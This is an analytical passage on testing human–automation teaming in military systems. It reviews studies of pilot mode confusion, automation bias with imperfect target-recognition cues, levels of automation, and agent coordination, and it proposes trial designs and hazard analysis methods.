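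A trial could separate the two explanations, outdated data and a fast pace. Testers would give targeting teams lists that included some buildings whose use had changed. Half the teams would have an updated database. The other half would have an outdated one and would have to find the changes in an unlinked tool or on a public map. In each group, some teams would review 50 targets a day and others several hundred. If teams with the outdated database missed the changes even at the slow pace, the data would be the main problem. If they found them at the slow pace but missed them at the fast one, pace would matter too. Testers would also need to give some teams the same fast workload without AI suggestions, because a commander can demand too many targets even when no AI is used.

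AI can also introduce false information before anyone selects a target. In September 2026, CNN reported on a false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship. Testers would need to measure both how often the software makes false statements and how often analysts pass them on. Analysts might pass them on because a well-written draft looks already verified.

### What case reports cannot show

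The public accounts of Patriot in 2003 do not report how often the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. The two shootdowns could be the only times the system made this mistake, in which case the crews' checks failed every time and are the priority to fix. They could also be two of 200 such mistakes, in which case the crews caught 99 percent of them and the priority is to reduce the classifier's errors. The reports on Minab likewise do not give the number of outdated targets that reviewers removed before the strikes.

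Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge decisions. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually took no disciplinary action. Investigators could judge the director more fairly by showing the same displays to other crews who do not know the outcome and counting how many stop the missile.

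Hindsight can also make warnings look more precise than they were. One of the Army's investigators told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the 2003 war. But Hawley says his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than when or how often. His warning gave the Army good reason to test automatic mode with crews, but commanders could not have used it to predict how many aircraft they would lose.

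Secrecy makes the evidence harder to check. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and then released only a summary. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the Board acknowledges that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

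## Experiments on mode confusion, loss of situation awareness and coordination

Experiments can supply the counts that the Patriot reports lack, because researchers can put every participant through the same event and record how many handle it correctly. But researchers have to choose the events in advance, and they can usually recruit only a few dozen people. Much of the experimental work on mode confusion used airline pilots, whose cockpits already had automation with many modes in the 1980s.

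### What pilots knew about their automation

An airliner's flight management system can steer the aircraft, control its speed and follow a stored route. Pilots can type a whole flight path on a keyboard, or set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, on a separate panel. Each method has its own modes, and short labels on the main flight display show which are active.

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports three linked studies of this system on the Boeing 737-300. The first was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. The respondents had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. These percentages may be too high for the airline as a whole, since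 only 15 percent of the pilots replied and those with a bad experience had more reason to.

The pilots' descriptions of incidents are more useful than the percentages. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

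Sarter and Woods next watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon learned the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many could not explain how parts of the system affected each other. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal take-off but be unable to work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off.

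The two researchers used these findings to design an experiment. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. The scenario included tasks and faults that matched the problems in the survey, and an observer asked questions during quiet periods.

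Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when they had to predict what the automation would do. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked them how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the throttle levers back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push the levers forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it didn't know the reason for it. Only three pilots could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and seven could not name any.

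Experience in airline service made a large difference to only three of the tasks. Pilots can fly for years without meeting a situation that exposes a gap in their knowledge, and when they do, they can often switch to a simpler mode. An army therefore can't assume that experienced operators understand a system's unusual modes.

Many of these results came from pilots' answers to questions, and a pilot who forgets to mention a step might still carry it out from habit. The researchers also used only one cockpit design, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the displays from those of the training. But their method suits military testing. Sarter and Woods argue that a realistic simulator provides only the background for a test, and that experimenters must script the events that trigger the behaviour they want to study. A tester could do the same for a drone by asking crews who already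 fly it what has surprised them, then building those situations into a trial.

### How a mode change goes unnoticed

Suppose a pilot selects a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb and sets a very high rate. The aircraft loses speed as it climbs, so the automation switches to another mode to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb may then change sharply even though the pilot has done nothing. Pilots in the survey made 28 reports of surprise at automatic mode changes, most of them about this one.

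The pilot's only direct notice of a mode change may be a new label on the flight display. A green box appears briefly around each new label, yet pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the changes, according to Boeing research quoted in a Flight Safety Foundation article (2008).

A pilot who reads the new label must also know what the mode does. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, none of the six pilots in training could say what would happen if they asked for too steep a climb, and neither could five of the 14 experienced pilots. Mode confusion can therefore result from a combination of an automatic change, a faint signal and a gap in the pilot's knowledge.

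Operators can't always work out the mode by remembering which buttons they pressed, because airspeed or altitude can also change it. An air-defence console that changed mode when a data link failed would cause the same problem. Testers can ask the developer for a list of every mode change the software can make without a command, or look for such changes with model checking, an automated search of the system's possible states. They can then trigger those changes in a trial while the crew is busy.

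Later aircraft had the same problem. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) describe automation surprises on the Airbus A320, including cases where the automation did nothing when pilots expected it to act. They attribute such surprises to a mismatch between what people and machines can do. In a follow-up paper of the same title, Sarter and Woods (2000) report a full-mission simulator study and again reject the view that poor mode awareness is simply a fault in the pilot.

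If they are right, telling crews to monitor more carefully will not be enough. Researchers needed to find out where pilots look and whether pilots who look at the right label understand it.

### Looking at the mode without understanding it

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all current on the Boeing 747-400, each flew an hour-long simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The experimenters changed the runway and the altitude limits, removed the vertical guidance during the approach, and sometimes displayed a false mode label to see if the pilot would notice. After the flight, they tested what each pilot knew about the automation.

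One event put the aircraft into a cruise mode in which it would not start its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was active in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

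This result separates two problems that need different solutions. A brighter label might help a pilot who never looks at the mode, but it would do little for the nine who looked and did not act. They may have read the label without taking it in, or they may not have known what the mode would do, in which case better training or fewer modes might help. If a trial recorded only whether the aircraft descended on time, all 16 pilots' failures would look the same.

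Eye-tracking alone would also be misleading, because it would record that the nine pilots had checked the mode. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining it with measures of what the pilot does, what the aircraft does, what the pilot says aloud, and what the pilot knows about the mode. Testers can also briefly hide the display and ask the operator for a current value. This shows whether the operator's picture is up to date, but it may prompt the operator to pay more attention to that value afterwards.

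Twenty pilots are too few to measure a failure rate precisely. If four of 20 succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 6 to 44 percent. Even the top of that range is low enough for a manufacturer to conclude that the mode is a problem.

The pilot in the other seat worked for the experimenters, so the study doesn't show how often a second pilot would have caught the error. A second pilot may help less than airlines expect. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggests that monitoring may fall short partly because both pilots monitor in parallel. Two people who look at the same instruments at the same time will also tend to neglect the same ones, so their misses are correlated, as those of an aid and its operator can be. A trial of a two-person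 drone station should use both operators and record where each looks.

### Taking over after the automation fails

The pilots in these studies were still giving the automation instructions. Operators who only watch have a different problem, which Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris examined in a 1995 experiment. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Their level of control ranged from full to none. Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

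People who had worked with full automation took longer to make their next decision and understood the situation less well than people who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of control reduced this loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought it probably occurred because people had gone from working through the problem to watching the machine do it.

The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a skill through months without practice, one of Bainbridge's main concerns, so it isolates the loss of awareness from the loss of skill. An operator in service could suffer from both, so the delay might be longer than in the laboratory. But a navigation problem on a computer lacks the alarms, colleagues and procedures that might help a real crew recover.

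*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined which parts of a task to automate. While the automation worked, people performed best when it carried out the chosen actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. A test without a failure would therefore have shown only the benefit of automating this step.

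*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation, partial and full, in a targeting experiment. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Both levels of automation reduced errors in a tracking task. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper uses these results to argue that pilots should keep the final decision on weapon release. But a fast response in a monitoring task does not show that a pilot would reject a wrong target. To test that, testers would have to include wrong targets and count how many the pilots attack.

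### The trade-off between routine work and failures

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked conditions by *degree of automation*, which rises as the machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

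For a target-recognition aid, that boundary lies between drawing boxes around possible vehicles and recommending which one to attack. An army that adds recommendations in a software update should therefore not rely on an earlier trial in which the aid only drew boxes.

Whether the trade-off is worth making depends partly on how often the automation fails. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves g seconds on each routine decision and adds L seconds when the automation fails. It saves time on average if the failure rate p satisfies:

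p < g / (g + L)

If g is 5 seconds and L is 45 seconds, the higher degree of automation saves time as long as fewer than one decision in ten involves a failure. In a trial with no failures, it would always save time. But average time saved can be the wrong measure for a weapon. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide may not have time for even one 45-second delay, however much time it saved on earlier decisions. An enemy can also raise p, for example by jamming a sensor, so the failure rate may be much lower in peacetime trials than in combat.

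*Automation and expert crews*

Some later writers, such as Johnson (2025) in a paper on industrial systems, treat the trade-off as established. Jamieson and Skraaning have challenged this. They doubt that researchers can predict performance in any reasonably complex system from simpler experiments, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from the parts.

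The two researchers also tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operators in a full plant simulator and did not find it. This is evidence against applying the meta-analysis directly to professional crews. Licensed operators know their plant, work in teams and practise for emergencies, which could protect them from the delays seen in laboratory participants.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable form of automation, had not measured routine performance, had assessed situation awareness poorly, and might have had too little data to detect an effect. They also said the operators' own ratings gave some support to the trade-off.

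The missing measure of routine performance is a serious objection. The claim is that more automation helps when it works and hurts when it fails, so an experiment has to measure both effects. The number of crews also matters, because a result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a large effect. To show that the trade-off is absent, researchers would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any harm that operators would care about.

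These objections weaken the evidence that the trade-off is absent among expert crews, but they don't show that it is present. The 18 experiments give good reason to expect it in tasks like theirs. For experienced crews in complex control rooms, the question is still open. The airline studies by Sarter and her colleagues can't settle it, because they showed that experienced pilots misunderstood particular modes but did not compare higher and lower degrees of automation.

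A commander doesn't have to wait for researchers to agree on the general trade-off. Testers can have trained crews use the proposed system at two degrees of automation, each with and without a failure, and compare the results. If the more automated version does better in both conditions, the trade-off is no reason to reject it.

Research on driving suggests another variable for such a trial, whether operators turn to other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a literature review, found that drivers with automation had less situation awareness than manual drivers when they did so. Turning to other tasks is partly the driver's choice, which may help explain why results vary so much. In a newer meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe earlier findings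 on partly automated driving as mixed. For example, some studies report a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others do not.

An operator will probably watch the screen throughout a trial if an observer is behind the chair, but might write reports or answer messages when alone on a night shift. Testers should therefore give operators the other work they would have in service and let them choose when to do it. Otherwise the trial may overestimate how aware operators will be in service.

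### More autonomy without better coordination

In the takeover experiments, problems became visible when the automation failed. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues tested whether greater autonomy could cause problems even when the machine made no mistakes. They used a computer game, Blocks World for Teams, in which players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Players see only the room they are in and can't see each other.

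In the main experiment, 24 students at Delft University of Technology each played with one software agent. Both the student and the agent controlled a simulated robot. Every student played at four levels of autonomy.

| Level of autonomy | What the agent did without instructions |
|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing, so the student controlled both robots |
| Automated actions | Carried out the movements for each decision the student made |
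| Choice of room | Also decided which room to search |
| Full autonomy | Also decided whether to search or deliver, and which block to pick up |

The agent remembered everything it had seen, did its tasks efficiently, and reported only that it had finished each assigned task. Because it was designed this way, a test of the agent alone would have shown it to be fully reliable at every level.

As the agent's autonomy increased, the students gave fewer commands and found the agent less demanding to work with. They also found it harder to keep track of what it was doing and would do next. With full autonomy, the agent blocked the student at a doorway much more often, and the two sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. A student who knew the agent already had a red block would have gone for a different colour.

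The effect on the team's overall speed is less clear. Average completion times improved as autonomy increased and then got worse, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If autonomy had no effect, differences this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Johnson and colleagues also point out that full autonomy was not the fastest condition for 83 percent of the students. This is weak evidence against full autonomy, because the figure would be 75 percent if all four conditions were equally good, a difference of about two students.

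The evidence on mistakes is thin as well, because players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them with full autonomy. The doorway collisions and duplicated work are better evidence because they show directly how the players got in each other's way. Most students also preferred the version in which the agent chose the room but left the overall plan to them, and 63 percent thought it had performed best. Some explained that they could anticipate what the agent would do.

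As the agent's autonomy increased, it spent much less time idle, but the team did about the same amount of work and showed no reliable gain in speed. Developers who measured only the agent's idle time would see an improvement. Similarly, a drone programme that counted each aircraft's hours of useful activity could overstate its progress if two drones searched the same valley.

Johnson and colleagues explain the problem by *interdependence*, meaning that what one player should do depends on what the other is doing. The fully autonomous agent could make its own choices but did not share them. In a smaller study, twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 percent of their messages were of kinds the task did not strictly require, such as saying where they had seen a colour or that they had just picked one up. When the required order of blocks became more complex,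 progress updates became the most common kind.

This shows what people choose to tell each other, but not that the same messages from a machine would have solved the students' problem. The main experiment had no version in which a fully autonomous agent also reported what it was carrying and where it was going, so the poor coordination could have come from the lack of information or from the student's loss of control over the plan. The participants were also adult students who played a simple game for a short time, and they might have learned to work around the agent with more practice.

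A military trial could supply the missing comparison. Testers would have crews search an area with drones at two levels of autonomy, with and without automatic messages about each drone's next move. They would count targets found, duplicated searches and near-collisions, and periodically ask the crews where each drone was going. If highly autonomous drones worked well only with the messages, the developer would know to improve the messages before reducing autonomy. The trial should also vary how many drones each crew controls, since a message that helps with two drones may go unread with ten.

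## Experiments on imperfect cues in aided target recognition

A crew that reads a message and acts on it can still go wrong if the message is false. In *aided target recognition*, software marks possible targets, and each mark is a cue. Experimenters make some cues wrong, or leave some targets unmarked, and count the errors people make.

### How a cue changes a search

A cue draws the eye to the marked place. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, explain why this speeds up search with a serial model, in which a person inspects objects one at a time. In the simplest such model, someone looking for one object among N inspects (N + 1)/2 of them on average, and a perfect cue reduces this to one. With 49 objects and 0.3 seconds for each, the cue saves about seven seconds. NUILab's *visual search notifications*, a summary from the researchers'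 laboratory, reports that correct guidance saved about 7 to 8 seconds.

A cue also changes how much evidence a person needs before saying "target", which is sensible up to a point. Suppose an aid marks 90 percent of the scenes that contain a target and 5 percent of those that don't. A mark is then 18 times as likely in a scene with a target as in an empty one, so the operator should accept a blurrier shape in a marked place than in an unmarked one. Operators go wrong when they lower their threshold so far that they report a target because of the mark alone.

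Finally, cues can make operators search uncued areas less. An operator may move on to the next picture after finding a vehicle inside a box, or may assume that a picture without a box is empty.

A wrong cue leads to commission errors because it draws the operator's eye to the wrong place, where the operator expects a target and so needs less evidence to report one. It also leads to omission errors because the operator searches less elsewhere. The same aid can therefore speed up a search and cause both kinds of error.

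In an experiment by Warden and colleagues, 56 participants looked for objects while wearing a headset that added cues to their view, and for one group 17 percent of the cues were wrong. Cues marking the object's location helped more than a picture of the object. But participants were also more likely to follow a wrong cue without checking when it was of the most effective type. Testers who compare displays using only correct cues might therefore choose the display whose errors operators are least likely to catch.

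### When targets are rare

The aid described above, with its 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate, looks good on paper. If 2 percent of scenes contain a target, it gives the right answer in about 95 percent of scenes. But, as on the quiet road in the earlier example, most of its cues are wrong:

share of cues that are right = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27 percent

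Accuracy is again a poor guide, since an aid that never marked anything would score 98 percent.

With the same aid, only about one unmarked scene in 470 contains a target, so an operator has good reason to skip unmarked scenes, even though they contain a tenth of all the targets. The one-in-470 figure changes greatly if testers put a target in half the scenes to collect data faster.

| | Targets in 2% of scenes | Targets in 50% of scenes |
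|---|---|---|
| Cues that are right | 27% | 95% |
| Unmarked scenes that contain a target | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Scenes the aid gets right | 95% | 92.5% |

Operators in the second kind of trial would learn to follow cues, which are nearly always right, and to keep checking unmarked scenes, where they would find a target about one time in ten. In service they might learn to doubt cues and stop checking unmarked scenes. The trial could then overestimate commission errors and underestimate omission errors, even with the same software and operators.

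### Errors with a fallible monitor

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran the best-known comparison of people with and without an imperfect aid. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the comparison, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and results in detail.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the right button. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

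| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Yet they did better overall, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

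The aid raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. By the g / (g + L) rule used earlier for time lost to automation failures, the aid increases total correct responses as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five. This assumes that the students would have used a worse aid in the same way and that all errors are equally serious, but for a weapon, one wrong engagement could easily outweigh all the gains.

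On average, the students thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable when it was actually 94 percent reliable, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66), though neither correlation shows that the feeling caused the errors.

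In this experiment, anyone who followed a wrong directive had clearly made a mistake, because the gauges were always right. Drone video is usually more ambiguous, so an operator who mistakes a blurred tractor for an armoured vehicle may have given the cue reasonable weight and been unlucky. Testers can measure the cue's effect by showing the same tractor to other operators without the cueing box. If 10 percent of them call it an armoured vehicle, compared with 40 percent of those who see the box, the cue raises the error rate by about 30 percentage points.

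How much an aid helps also depends on how hard the task is without it. Maltz and Shinar (2003), in *New Alternative Methods of Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition*, varied the difficulty of the search and the reliability of the cues. Cues generally helped with complex searches but made performance worse on easy ones. People relied on cues more when the task was difficult and when they thought the cues were reliable. An aid might therefore look useless in a trial with vehicles on open ground in clear weather, but worth buying in a trial with vehicles under trees.

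### Missing a more important target

An aid can be right about one target and still cause an operator to miss another. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this with eight Army personnel and eight civilians. Each wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display and sat in a room with pictures of hilly terrain on the walls. They looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines while monitoring a bar on the display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier. One trial in ten included a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. The experimenters had told participants to prioritize it over everything else, and had made it stand out more from the background than the other targets.

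Participants found mines much faster with an arrow than without one, and were just as accurate. But they reported the nuclear device in only 53 percent of trials when it was near a tank marked by an arrow, compared with 72 percent when it was near a soldier with no arrow.

The design makes it hard to say how much of this difference was due to the arrow. Tanks always had an arrow and soldiers never did, so differences in how the two targets looked might also have mattered. Participants could also report only one object per trial, so if an arrow led them to the tank within a few seconds, they had less time to come across the nuclear device. A scout in the field could report the tank and keep looking. To find out whether operators stop searching, testers should let the search continue after the first report.

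Later work from the same research programme varied how reliable the cues were. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) describes an experiment in which 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were 100 or 75 percent reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that people detected unexpected targets near a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable, presumably because they trusted the cues less and so searched more widely.

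If operators trust an aid more as it improves, a better detector may help the team less than its component score suggests. Suppose an aid misses 10 percent of targets and operators overlook 40 percent of the targets it misses. A software update cuts the aid's misses to 5 percent, but operators come to trust it more and now overlook 80 percent of the targets it misses. Assuming they confirm every correct mark, the team misses 4 percent of all targets both before and after the update.

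In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) had participants watch a scene in a video game and click on threats. Some versions of the game marked the common threats with cues, but none marked the rare one. In the first experiment, where the rare threat appeared repeatedly, cues improved detection of the common threats without the predicted harm to the search for the rare one, although the results leaned in that direction. In the second, each participant met the rare threat only once, and those with cues missed it more often than those without. Even cues that gave no useful information increased the misses. A third experiment, in virtual reality, closely reproduced the result for informative cues, but the results for uninformative cues were closer to those for no cues.

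The first two experiments may have had different results because people learn to look for rare threats when they encounter them repeatedly. But repetition may not be the whole explanation, since the first experiment also compared each person with and without cues, while the second compared different people. Still, how operators respond to the first unmarked target in a trial may best predict what they would do in service.

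### Ignoring cues that are right

People sometimes rely too little on an aid. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 university students, who tended to rely on their own judgement over an aid's. They said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but they were more likely to neglect the automated ones. The researchers suggest that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its mistakes stand out. *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues) also found that people screening X-ray images often disregarded advice, whether they believed it came from a machine or a person.

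These results don't contradict Skitka's. Her students were busy with the joystick, so checking the aid took effort. Someone who only has to study a picture already has an opinion when the advice arrives. This explanation is a guess, but testers can check it by giving operators the same pictures with and without other work. They should also count the correct cues that operators reject, as well as the wrong ones they accept.

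Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked whether knowledge of AI affects this balance. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries with varying levels of AI development. After some practice, participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They answered, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also affected whether people changed their answers.

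If the same pattern holds among soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could move some recruits from distrust to over-reliance. But the survey compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it can't show what a course would do. Its participants were members of the public whose mistakes harmed nobody. They also judged one aircraft at a time, with advice on each, so the survey provides little evidence about targets that an aid leaves unmarked. The survey's main strength is its size, which allowed Horowitz and Kahn to detect a curved relationship that an experiment with 24 people would almost certainly miss.

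### Comparing remedies

One remedy is to tell operators how reliable the aid is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with an aid that queries a transponder on the target. If the aid gets a reply, it identifies the soldier as friendly. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and the target could be an enemy or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder, much like the Tornado over Kuwait.

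The 24 participants used versions of the aid that differed in reliability, and the researchers told half of them how reliable each version was. Those who were told were better at adjusting how readily they treated a target as hostile when the reliability changed. But across participants, belief about the aid's reliability did not correlate with reliance on it, while trust did. Operators may therefore know how reliable an aid is without adjusting their reliance to match.

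An army would also have to give operators the right number. In the rare-target example, "95 percent accurate" is true but could lead operators to accept nearly every cue. They need to know that about 27 percent of the aid's cues are right, and that this share will rise if they move to an area with more targets. For a transponder aid, the chance that an "unknown" is friendly depends on how many friendly units are nearby. Disclosing the true figure can also increase over-reliance. Skitka's students had underestimated their aid, so an accurate figure might have led them to follow even more of its wrong directives.

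Explanations can have a similar effect. In a 2003 study, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an aid make errors distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless they were told why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

Training had a clearer benefit in a second experiment in the NASA report. Skitka had 144 students use the same kind of simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong directives, while those who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Telling students that they must verify every directive had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

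Adding a second person didn't reliably reduce either kind of error. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, but real crew members have other work too. None of the training reduced omission errors, likely because nothing prompts people to check when a directive is missing, whereas a wrong directive gives them something specific to check.

A *likelihood display* shows how certain the aid is, for example with a solid box for a probable target and a dashed one for a possible target. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, found that such displays could improve how people divided their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task. In a dissertation on conflict alerts, Colcombe compared two-stage and three-stage alerts and varied the threshold. More false alarms led to worse tracking and less accurate memory in other tasks, and the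 graded alerts did not offset these effects. The results may differ because of the tasks or the alarms, so an army can't assume that dashed boxes will compensate for a low threshold.

Changing the threshold itself has a more predictable effect, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, acting when the aid alerts, from *reliance*, not acting when it is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment in which 32 students did a tracking task while an aid monitored a system for faults. An aid that often gave false alarms hurt overall performance more than one that often missed faults. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly reduced reliance. Raising the threshold could therefore help a busy operator, as Sorkin and Woods's model predicts.

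These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Teaching people about both errors has the clearest measured effect on commission errors. The evidence for reducing omission errors is much weaker. Less reliable cues helped people find unexpected targets, but making an aid worse on purpose would sacrifice its benefits, and Bainbridge had warned that operators would stop trusting it. Testers could instead show each picture without boxes for a few seconds before turning the aid on. This would make operators search the whole picture first, but it would also lose some of the time the aid saves.

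### From students and still pictures to crews

Professionals make these errors too. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots faced events that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change the results. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information, and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Testers therefore need to record the displays, because they can't rely on a debriefing to establish what operators saw.

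In the study by Yeh and colleagues, military experience made no detectable difference to how quickly or accurately people found mines, although the Army participants were better at recalling where targets had been. With only eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It shows that some soldiers responded to cues much as civilians did, but not that trained drone crews would make the same number of errors.

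It is also hard to predict whether error rates from still pictures are too high or too low for drone video. A moving vehicle attracts attention even without a box, so operators might overlook fewer unmarked targets in video. But a vehicle in video can leave the frame before anyone looks at it. Real cues may also be slightly misplaced, or crowded together with other symbols. Yeh, Wickens and colleagues varied both cue precision and clutter in experiments on helmet-mounted and handheld displays (*Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, 2001), and a trial of a military aid could do the same.

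Realistic trials take a long time. If 2 percent of scenes contain a target and the aid misses a tenth of targets, an unmarked target appears about once in 500 scenes. At ten seconds a scene, an operator would see one about every 83 minutes, and testers would need about 42 hours of watching to collect 30. Crews may also be on guard after their first unmarked target. If testers count only that first one, they would need about 100 crews with the cue and another 100 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 72 versus 53 percent.

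Few armed forces could spare 200 crews for one test. They could instead measure the cue's effect on many soldiers in a simple simulator, then put a smaller number of full crews through long watches to see whether the result looks similar. Testers can also add some unmarked targets while keeping them rare. Using four in every 500 scenes instead of one would give them four times as much data, and fewer than 1 percent of the unmarked scenes would contain a target.

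## Hazard analysis and formal modelling before a trial

Trials with full crews are expensive, so testers can usually include only a few events in each. Past accidents and experiments suggest some events to try, but a new system may fail in ways that earlier ones did not. Analysts can look for such failures before the system exists. They can use STPA, a hazard analysis method based on the accident model STAMP, to work through the commands that people and machines give each other. They can also use formal modelling, in which a computer searches for sequences of events that would leave an operator with a false belief about the machine.

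### Broken parts and unsafe commands

In an older method, *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list a system's parts, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) groups FMEA with methods that estimate each part's chance of failure and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system. This works if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. Leveson and Thomas think these conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but not for complex systems that rely on software.

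In one of their examples, Navy aircraft were moving missiles from one place to another. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software had a rule to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Apparently nobody knew about the rule. An engineer looking only for broken parts would have found none, because the pilot followed the plan and the software worked as designed.

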